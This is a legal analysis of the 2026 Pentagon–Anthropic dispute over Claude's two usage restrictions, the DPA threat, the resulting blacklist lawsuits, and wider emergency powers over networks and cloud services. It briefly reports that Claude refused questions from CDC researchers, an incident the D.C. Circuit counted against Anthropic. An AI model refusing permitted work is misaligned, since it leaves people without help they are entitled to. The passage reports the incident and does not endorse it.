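Biden had used the DPA to ask AI developers questions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act's stronger powers to make one of them, Anthropic, supply its model on the military's terms. Three days later he blacklisted the company instead, and he never issued the order. The courts have since dealt only with the blacklist, so no judge has decided whether the government can use the DPA to make a developer sell its model for uses the developer forbids, or change the model itself.

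### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

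The military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see how the military was using Claude, so it relied on the contract to uphold them.

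In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new military platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms in every department contract for AI services. Rozenshtein notes that officials had 180 days to make the change.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the limit on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for them and a mistake could kill people. He supported the limit on surveillance because, he argued, AI could use information about Americans in ways lawmakers had not foreseen. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

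Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides mainly disagreed about who should have the power to rule out such uses. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later put the objection in more practical terms, saying that the department's suppliers include weapons developers, who could not use Claude for their work under Anthropic's terms.

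Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, called the Pentagon's handling of the dispute unprofessional, and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, accused it of bullying an American company. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill in March that would limit both uses. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the rules, and thinks Anthropic would then be far more comfortable selling to the military.

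### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei said on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

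At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Neither man mentioned the DPA in these announcements.

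The ban on commercial activity could have done more damage than a DPA order. Anthropic runs Claude largely on computing capacity rented from Amazon and Google, both major Pentagon contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that if the two companies had obeyed Hegseth literally, Anthropic would have lost the compute it needs to operate. They compared the ban to the restrictions on the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, which had required an act of Congress. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of Hegseth's order.

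Negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here", but the two sides did not reach a deal.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
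|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate the product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the designation |
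| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won | 25 September: the government won, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of either law, a 2025 order that excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts. They knew of no earlier designation of an American company.

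In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open arguments about contract terms. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond before blacklisting it. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contest, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it.

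Lin counted the DPA threat against the government. An order under the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear that it would sabotage its own software. Rozenshtein had made a similar point the day after the threat. However, the military could reasonably find a model very useful and still distrust a supplier that limits its use, and might then either compel the supplier or replace it. This would explain why Hegseth presented the two measures as alternatives, but not why he ordered private companies to stop trading with Anthropic altogether.

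The D.C. Circuit judges took a much broader view of the risk, reasoning that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but that the error was harmless. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy on AI safety, had prompted the designation.

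The D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had given little weight to what seems to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision because she thought that FASCSA, like section 3252, required malicious intent.

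The majority's reading could affect every developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. It also proved Endrias and Rozenshtein partly wrong. They had predicted in March that the designation would not hold up, assuming from Hegseth's announcement that he was using only section 3252. Supporters of the Pentagon think the California ruling was the mistaken one. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

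Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

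### Priority access to the existing service

If Hegseth had invoked the DPA, the legal outcome would have depended on what he demanded. The mildest demand would have been a rated order for Claude as Anthropic already sold it. Rozenshtein regards this use of the Act as well established, and it was never in dispute.

Suppose Anthropic's servers can handle one million requests an hour and customers are sending 1.2 million, of which 50,000 come from the military. Under a rated order, all 50,000 military requests would go through, along with about 83 per cent of other customers' requests.

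The order would have given the Pentagon faster service under its existing contract, but it would not have removed the two restrictions the Pentagon disliked. A supplier can refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

### The same model without the restrictions

Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth most likely wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits. In his view, the case would depend on whether Claude without those limits is an existing product on new terms or a new product.

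The government could argue that the model would not change, because its weights and abilities would stay the same. Some of the facts Lin later recorded support this. The two restrictions existed only as written terms, and Anthropic had already given the military looser terms than other customers and offered to loosen them further, which suggests that its terms were negotiable. Anthropic could answer that its usage policy is part of the service, and that it offers nobody a version of Claude without these two limits.

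A priority rating would run into the rule on regular terms of sale, though Commerce could direct Anthropic to accept the order anyway. Allocation looks more promising for the government because the DPA's allocation power includes the words "upon such conditions" and a company has no optional grounds for refusing an allocation order. Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analysed how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation wording arguably favours the government.

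That may be too generous to the government. An order meant to change Anthropic's terms would fit badly with Commerce's rule that a company must keep its earlier terms under an allocation, although that rule exists to protect buyers. The military also already had enough access to Claude, so Hegseth would have been using a rationing power to get broader permission to use it. Officials could rewrite Commerce's rule more easily than they could get around this second objection, which depends on the ordinary meaning of "allocate".

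Even if the military had won this argument, it might have gained less than it hoped, because a model trained to refuse certain requests may keep refusing them after the contract changes. Officials might have had to demand a different model to be sure of getting answers.

### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude would have been the hardest for the government to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, the former judge who studied the allocation power, notes that the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA believe the Act lets the government make companies supply things they do not normally make. Baker thinks the text does not grant this power, and that if Congress had meant to grant it, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

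Commerce's rules partly support him, because by default a company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". General Motors did not want to invoke that rule over ventilators in 2020, so the episode did not test it.

Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court had relied on that same month to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine is less of an obstacle under the DPA than under most statutes, because Congress plainly wrote the DPA to let presidents direct parts of the economy. The obstacle grows as the government's demand moves further from priority for an existing product.

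The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item, and officials could describe retraining in those words. But in the California case, Anthropic's head of public sector business testified that the company cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one. The D.C. Circuit seems to have seen this differently. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it significant that Anthropic could in theory push updates. If a court treated retraining as an update to a product the company already sells, the objection about new products would be much weaker.

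The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order because the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Investigators got into the phones by other means, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Rozenshtein notes that the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, because Congress did give the president power to compel production. He still thinks judges might balk at forcing a company to build something at odds with its product.

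Even a valid order might not produce a useful model. A rating could bind Anthropic but not the researchers who know how to train Claude, some of whom might well have resigned. A company can also obey such an order slowly and badly, and officials would struggle to prove that this was deliberate.

### Free speech

Forced retraining would raise a First Amendment problem that an order for steel does not. Anthropic could argue that deciding what Claude will say is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and that the government would be making it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. Legal scholars disagree about whether it covers training AI models.

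The government could answer that it wanted a working tool and did not care about the company's message. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that Congress could require law schools to give military recruiters equal access, partly because nobody would mistake a recruiter's views for the school's. Users of a classified network would be even less likely to mistake the model's answers for Anthropic's opinions. But the law schools only had to give recruiters access, whereas Anthropic would have to change how its model behaves.

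The argument would be much weaker against an order that only removed the contractual limits, since the company would not have to create anything. Lin's ruling would not settle either case. She decided that officials had punished Anthropic for its public statements, and she expressly did not decide its claim of viewpoint discrimination. If officials issued an order without first insulting the company, there might be no evidence of retaliation.

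### What a company could do with such an order

A company that has no permitted ground for rejecting the order within the short deadlines described earlier risks prosecution if it openly defies the order, because wilful disobedience is a crime. Bullock thought the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The steel companies did much the same in 1952.

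Compliance under protest is riskier for an AI developer than it was for a steel company. The government could hand back a steel mill after losing in court. If Anthropic signed away the two restrictions, the military could begin the forbidden uses the same day, and the company could not see them or switch the model off. Anthropic would therefore need a court order before it signed, or a promise from the government to wait. An order to retrain a model would leave more time for a court challenge, because retraining would take weeks or longer.

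The Anthropic cases give some idea of how quickly judges would act. Lin blocked the blacklisting 17 days after the company sued. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation after 30 days. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was fighting Iran at the time, and the military was using Claude in those operations. A president who issued a DPA order during a war could expect some judges to reason the same way.

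### Whether the threat changed anyone's behaviour

Baker has observed that merely having a power can be enough for the government to get results through consultation. Rozenshtein thought the uncertainty over the DPA might be intentional, because Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough. Other developers' agreements are only weak evidence for this idea.

By 25 February, the day after the threat, other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Hegseth had told Anthropic that it was the only supplier raising these concerns. The DPA threat is unlikely to explain agreements that companies had already made. They had an obvious commercial reason to sign, and they may also have noticed the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic, which had not signed.

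OpenAI signed its own classified deal on 28 February, the day after the blacklisting. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein report some doubt about this, because the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use", with limits tied to laws and policies that the government can change. Amodei called the deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. If the sceptics are right, OpenAI accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, although by then the Pentagon had moved from the DPA threat to the blacklist. Otherwise, the Pentagon agreed to much the same limits for which it had punished Anthropic.

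Anthropic did not give way, although it estimated that the blacklist could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It kept negotiating until at least 4 March, so the pressure may have brought a deal closer, but officials were using several kinds at once.

The blacklist had much clearer effects. In the four weeks before Lin blocked it, federal agencies shut off Claude and defence contractors began reviewing whether they could keep using it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

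The Commerce Department's 2021 threat to the chip companies had worked better. Those companies could satisfy officials without naming their customers. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop both restrictions, so it had no comparable way to comply in part.

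## Seizing communications networks, and the internet "kill switch" debate

Most surviving wartime seizure powers cover factories, and a data centre may not count as one. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives a president another route, because it lets him close or take over radio stations and wire facilities, and data centres contain a lot of wire. The American government had already seized both radio and wire networks during the First World War.

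### The Navy and radio

President Wilson took over radio on the day the United States entered World War I in April 1917, using authority he already had under a 1912 law. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that the Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network and closed all the rest. Amateurs had to lower their antennas and seal their equipment.

Government control solved a patent problem that the companies had not. Different firms held patents on parts of the same equipment, so each could block the others. The Navy promised to cover any infringement claims, which let manufacturers use all the patents.

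The Navy also bought radio companies and asked Congress for permanent control, but the purchases angered the House committee, which shelved the bill. The Navy still refused to return the industry to its largest owner, American Marconi, because it believed British interests controlled the company. It asked General Electric to help set up a new American firm, the Radio Corporation of America. The temporary seizure thus led to a change in ownership when the new firm took over Marconi's assets in exchange for shares.

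### A year of government telephones

Wilson needed a new law to seize the telephones. In the summer of 1918 telegraph workers were threatening to strike, and officials told Congress that a stoppage could harm the war effort. Wilson promised to use the power only if the strike happened. The House passed the resolution granting it by 222 votes to 4, and he signed it on 16 July. The union had already called off its strike, but on 22 July Wilson took over every telephone and telegraph system in the country, effective at midnight on 31 July.

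The joint resolution authorised Wilson to "supervise or to take possession" of any system until the countries at war had ratified a peace treaty. He gave control of the wires to the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, who had wanted to nationalise them for years.

The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies to carry on as usual, with all employees reporting to the same managers. In December he handed day-to-day control to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Under its contract with AT&T, the largest company, the government collected the revenue, paid the taxes, kept up the equipment and maintained AT&T's dividend of $8 a share. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government guaranteed the company's previous rate of return and took on all the risk.

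Wages and the price of copper had risen sharply, so Burleson introduced connection fees of $5 to $15, raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent and then raised local rates. Many people had expected the government to charge less because it did not need a profit. Even with the increases, the system lost money, and the Treasury had to pay the companies about $13 million.

Burleson also used his control to reshape the industry, whether or not the war required it. He approved 34 mergers of competing telephone companies. Wilson seized the undersea cables nine days before the armistice, and Burleson then ordered the Commercial Cable Company and its rival Western Union to operate as one. When Commercial refused, he put Western Union in charge of its cables, and he later removed Commercial's officers and directors from any role in running them.

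South Dakota sued to keep its own telephone rates. In *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Congress could authorise the takeover under its war power, and that federal officials could set even local rates. Some of the parties also argued that nothing justified the seizure and that Wilson had acted from improper motives. The Court replied that these were claims of an abuse of discretion, not a lack of power, and were "beyond the reach of judicial power".

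If a president seized a network today, its owner could argue under the 1919 ruling that the statute did not cover the property, but not that the seizure was unnecessary. Modern judges might examine the government's motives more closely, as Judge Rita Lin did in Anthropic's case in 2026, although she was applying the First Amendment.

By mid-1919 AT&T, the smaller companies, the state regulators and the unions wanted government control to end, and Congress ended it at midnight on 31 July, almost nine months after the fighting stopped. An AT&T vice president had told a House committee that each new telephone needed about $150 of investment and that the company had to "keep on building all the time". The Post Office had used its first connection fees partly to discourage new customers. A government that held an AI company for a year would also face this need for constant investment, because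 the company would fall behind its rivals unless somebody kept buying chips.

### What section 706 allows

The Communications Act of 1934 gave the president wartime powers over radio and let him give urgent messages priority, but it did not let him seize wires. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended adding that power. The committee thought the armed forces might need a line too urgently to negotiate with its owner, but it stressed that no agency planned to take over communications in general. Roosevelt signed the change into law in January 1942.

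The table follows the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*.

| Part of section 706 | Trigger | What the president can do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority | The United States is at war | Order communications carriers to put essential messages first |
| (b) Obstruction | The United States is at war | Use the armed forces to stop people obstructing communications by force or threats |
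| (c) Radio | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Suspend or amend the rules for radio stations, close them, remove their equipment, or let a government department use or control them |
| (d) Wire | A proclamation of a state or threat of war involving the United States | Do the same to "any facility or station for wire communication" |

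The trigger for radio is much easier to meet than the one for wire. A mobile phone mast is a radio station, so a president could close masts after a hurricane or a terrorist attack, but could close the fibre-optic cable that connects them only in a state or threat of war. A president could probably meet that condition without much trouble, because the section does not define a threat of war and requires a presidential proclamation, not a vote in Congress. During the fighting with Iran in 2026, a proclamation would have been easy to justify.

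The wire power ends six months after the war or threat is over, or earlier if both houses of Congress pass a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. Such a resolution would probably be unenforceable, because the Supreme Court objected to Congress bypassing the president when it ruled against single-house vetoes in 1983. Congress would then need to pass an ordinary law to end the power early, and the president could veto it.

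The section provides compensation only when the government uses or controls a facility. The owner of a closed facility would have to seek payment under the Constitution, and the gold mine owners lost that argument in 1958. If the government does use a facility, the president decides what it owes and asks Congress for the money. An owner who disputes the amount gets 75 per cent of it and can sue for more. Renting the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 accelerators for ninety days would cost $432 million. If officials took it over for that long and the president valued its use at $300 million, the cloud company would receive $225 million and would have to sue for the other $207 million.

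An executive who wilfully disobeys risks a $1,000 fine and a year in prison, and a company risks a $5,000 fine. But a person who disobeys in order to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to 20 years.

On 10 December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt used the section to issue an order on the control of radio stations and the priority of messages, acting through a board of communications and military officials. He extended the board's authority to wire facilities in March 1942. The government again took amateur radio operators off the air but left the telephone and telegraph companies in private hands. Truman abolished the board in February 1947. In 1951, during the Korean War, Congress extended the radio power to any device that enemy aircraft might use to find their way.

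In a 2012 order, President Obama assigned most of the section's powers to the director of the White House science office, who can use them only after the president makes the necessary proclamation. Fordham IPLJ's *The FOIA Fight for SOP 303* (2015) describes the order as confirming that the Department of Homeland Security can seize networks, but the notes to the Code do not support that reading.

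In January 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that broadband internet access is an information service, so providers do not act as carriers when they offer it. The priority power covers only carriers, which makes it hard to apply to internet traffic. Subsection (d) does not mention carriers, and the ruling does not affect it.

### The kill-switch bills

Section 706 attracted little public attention until Congress began to worry about cyberattacks. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency, after which a new office in the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency measures at critical infrastructure such as power grids and telephone networks. Opponents called this power an internet "kill switch."

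The bill was narrower than that name suggests:

- It applied only to systems whose disruption could cause a national or regional catastrophe.
- Officials had to choose the least disruptive measures feasible.
- Orders lasted 30 days at a time, and a committee amendment required the approval of Congress after 120 days.

Under the bill, officials might have ordered an electricity company to install a software fix or disconnect its control systems from the internet, but they could not have taken over any company. However, the bill did not list the permitted measures, so critics could reasonably fear that an official would order a provider to block a lot of traffic. Lieberman added to this fear when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability.

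The bill's sponsors answered that section 706 already gave presidents a blunter power. They were right about its scope, since subsection (d) does not require officials to choose the least disruptive option. However, the bill would have left that power in place and added a second one that did not depend on a threat of war. The Senate never voted on the bill.

Egypt became an example in the debate when its main internet providers disconnected within minutes of one another late on 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can deliver traffic to. The Egyptian providers withdrew about 3,500 of these announcements, which left computers elsewhere without a path to most of the country, so the government did not need to cut any cables. Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to obey an order to suspend mobile service.

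The shutdown lasted about five days and did not end the protests. Some of the largest were on 28 January, the first day without internet, and Mubarak resigned two weeks later. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at at least about $90 million.

An American president would find it much harder to shut down the internet as Egypt did, because Egypt had a handful of large providers, whereas the United States has thousands of networks with many connections to one another and to the rest of the world. A president would be more likely to target one provider or region.

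In February 2011 the three senators introduced a new version stating that no federal official could shut down the internet, even under section 706. It never came to a vote either. The ban might have had little effect, because a president could close ten facilities and deny that this amounted to shutting down the internet.

Later bills sought to change section 706 itself. In September 2020 Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters, with Representatives Tulsi Gabbard and Thomas Massie, proposed removing the president's power to close or take over networks. The bill brought together an unusual alliance of left and right, but it died in committee. Repeal seems to have made little progress in 2025 and 2026, when debate in Congress about emergency powers over technology centred on the DPA.

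### The secret protocol for mobile networks

The government has a separate procedure for mobile phones that does not rely on section 706. After the London bombings of July 2005, the authorities in New York cut off mobile service in several road tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. Fordham IPLJ reports that the government acknowledged the problems this caused, and a presidential advisory committee set out to create a proper process.

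The result was Standard Operating Procedure 303, from 2006. A senior state or federal homeland security official asks for a shutdown. A federal coordinating centre checks that the request is genuine, asks a fixed series of questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the phone companies. A similar process restores the service. The federal appeals court in Washington called this a "unified voluntary process" in the opinion reprinted in EPIC's *Cert Petition Appendix*.

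Most Americans did not know that officials could cut off mobile service until August 2011, when San Francisco's transit agency, BART, did so in some of its stations to disrupt a protest over a police shooting. BART controlled the underground equipment, so it did not need the federal protocol. California later passed a law that generally requires a court order for such shutdowns.

In July 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, requested the full protocol and the list of questions under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department of Homeland Security refused to release most of the material, and EPIC sued. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the department to release it. The appeals court reversed that decision in February 2015, reasoning that disclosure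 could endanger lives. According to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, the appeals court held that the department had properly withheld "much, if not all" of the document. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016, so the public still does not know which questions officials must answer before they cut off a city's phones.

The government could try a similar arrangement with the few companies that run most large data centres. A cloud company could agree in advance to suspend a customer at an official's request, and neither side would need section 706. But the company would risk legal liability, because without an order that triggers the DPA's liability shield, it might have to rely on its contract with the customer for protection.

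### Is a data centre a wire facility?

Much depends on how the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines wire communication. The definition covers sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection between the points of origin and reception, along with all facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission".

Some sites clearly qualify, such as a telephone exchange, an undersea cable landing station, or a building where internet providers connect their networks. A data centre used only to train a model is much harder to classify.

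The government would first argue that these words are broad. In a training run, thousands of accelerators constantly exchange results over cables, and these are signals in the ordinary sense. The definition does not require a human sender or a public service. The government could add that the developer's engineers send instructions to the site and receive results over an outside fibre connection.

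The government could also point out that subsection (a) applies to any "carrier", while subsection (d) applies to "any facility". Congress seems to have chosen the wider word deliberately. The 1941 House report justified the new power partly by noting that companies in other lines of business owned thousands of miles of wire. An owner therefore could not escape the power simply by showing that the site carried no public traffic.

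The owner's best reply is that a training cluster is not "for" communication, because it exists to do arithmetic and sends signals only as part of that work. A telephone exchange, by contrast, exists to carry messages. On this reading, the definition covers equipment that is incidental to transmission but not a cluster, where transmission only supports the computing. The private wires that worried Congress in 1941 presumably carried messages between people, even if the companies that owned them were not in the telephone business.

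The government's reading also has no obvious limit. Almost every modern factory, hospital and office contains computers that exchange signals over cables. If that were enough for the law to apply, Congress would have used a law about telephones and telegraphs to let a president close nearly any business in the country whenever war threatened. A court could reject that result under the major questions doctrine.

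Precedent also favours the owner. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington considered whether the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could require television makers to build in copy protection. The FCC relied on nearly identical wording about apparatus incidental to transmission. The court held that this wording gave the FCC authority over equipment only while it was taking part in a transmission, not over what a television did with a programme it had already received. By the same reasoning, communications law does not cover a cluster that has received its training data and is computing on it. The government could answer that the cluster's internal signals are themselves transmissions, and that the case concerned an agency's powers in peacetime, not a president's in wartime.

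The 1919 ruling would not settle this dispute. Judges might accept a president's word that there was a threat of war, but whether a cluster is a facility for wire communication is a question about the limits of the statute. If it is, the president would be acting with the authority of Congress, the strongest of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power. Otherwise, he would be close to Truman's position in the steel case.

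A court would probably rule for the owner of a site that only trains models. The government would have a better case against the hypothetical cloud company, which rents out 20,000 accelerators by the hour. If some customers use them to run messaging services or video calls, part of the site does carry communications. The owner could then argue that the president may close only that part, not the other 80,000 accelerators, much as subsection (d) separates a facility from its "apparatus and equipment".

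The president would have a stronger legal case for closing the fibre lines that serve the site, which are wire facilities on any reading. Closing them would cut off everyone who uses finished models hosted there over the internet. It would affect training less, because a run inside one building needs no outside connection once the data and code are there, provided that enough staff are on site. A run spread across several sites would stop, or continue in pieces, because the accelerators at different sites could no longer exchange results.

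## Emergency economic powers over cloud services and AI transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president act against a cloud company, a chip vendor or a bank, in peace or war, but only when a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest in the property involved. Its reach depends on who takes part in a transaction, whereas the president's power over wire networks depends on what a site does.

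### How IEEPA works

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 because presidents had stretched an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Roosevelt, for example, used it to close every bank in the country in March 1933. The House committee that drafted IEEPA deliberately left out the older law's powers over purely domestic transactions and its power to take ownership of foreign property.

A president has to take three steps:

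1. He identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, with all or a substantial part of its source abroad.
2. He declares a national emergency over that threat. He can then use the powers only to deal with it.
3. He, or a department he chooses, acts on transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest".

The statute lists nine actions for the third step: investigate, block (while an investigation is under way), regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent and prohibit. If a foreign company rented 5,000 accelerators from the hypothetical cloud company, officials could suspend the rental while they investigated, allow it on conditions, cancel it, or ban new rentals.

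Blocking freezes property without changing who owns it. Congress made an exception in 2001 that lets the president confiscate foreigners' property when the United States is at war or under attack, if he finds that they took part. The president can also require anyone to keep records of foreign transactions and hand them over. A company that obeys an order in good faith has a defence if its customer sues.

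IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, even indirectly:

- personal communications that transfer nothing of value;
- donations of food, clothing and medicine to relieve suffering, with some exceptions;
- imports or exports of information and informational materials, such as publications, films and news feeds;
- ordinary transactions connected with travel.

Congress added the exemption for information in 1988 and extended it to every format and medium in 1994. The exemption does not cover some material that export-control law restricts on security grounds. The Treasury also reads it as covering only works that already exist, so an American can import a finished film from a sanctioned country but cannot pay for a new one to be made.

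To renew an emergency for another year, the president publishes a notice and sends it to Congress in the ninety days before the emergency's anniversary. Congress can end an emergency sooner by joint resolution, which the president can veto. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

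The penalties are much heavier than under the DPA. The maximum civil penalty is about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and officials need not prove intent. If the cloud company breached an order by renting out those 5,000 accelerators for ninety days at $2 an hour each, the rental would be worth $21.6 million and the penalty could reach $43.2 million. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and twenty years in prison.

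### The 2019 technology order and the app bans

In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign technology in American networks. His order let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies controlled by a "foreign adversary" if it found that the transactions posed an undue or unacceptable risk. Most observers thought the target was Huawei, although the order did not name it.

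Commerce was slow to use the power. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) described the office in charge as having done relatively little enforcement until then. In June 2024 the office barred the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling software in the United States. The office could probably also stop a cloud company from buying Chinese network switches for an AI cluster, but the order gives it no authority over American switches.

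Trump had relied on the same emergency in August 2020 for orders against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. On 18 September, Commerce published the list of prohibited transactions, under which American app stores could no longer offer the apps and American companies would have to stop hosting their data and carrying their traffic. The hosting ban is the closest precedent for an emergency order requiring cloud companies to drop a named customer.

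Judges blocked the bans before they took full effect. In San Francisco, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for a group of WeChat users on 19 September. She thought the ban raised serious First Amendment questions, because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the ban on TikTok downloads on 27 September and the remaining restrictions, including the one on hosting, on 7 December. A third judge, in Pennsylvania, ruled for three people who made their living from TikTok videos.

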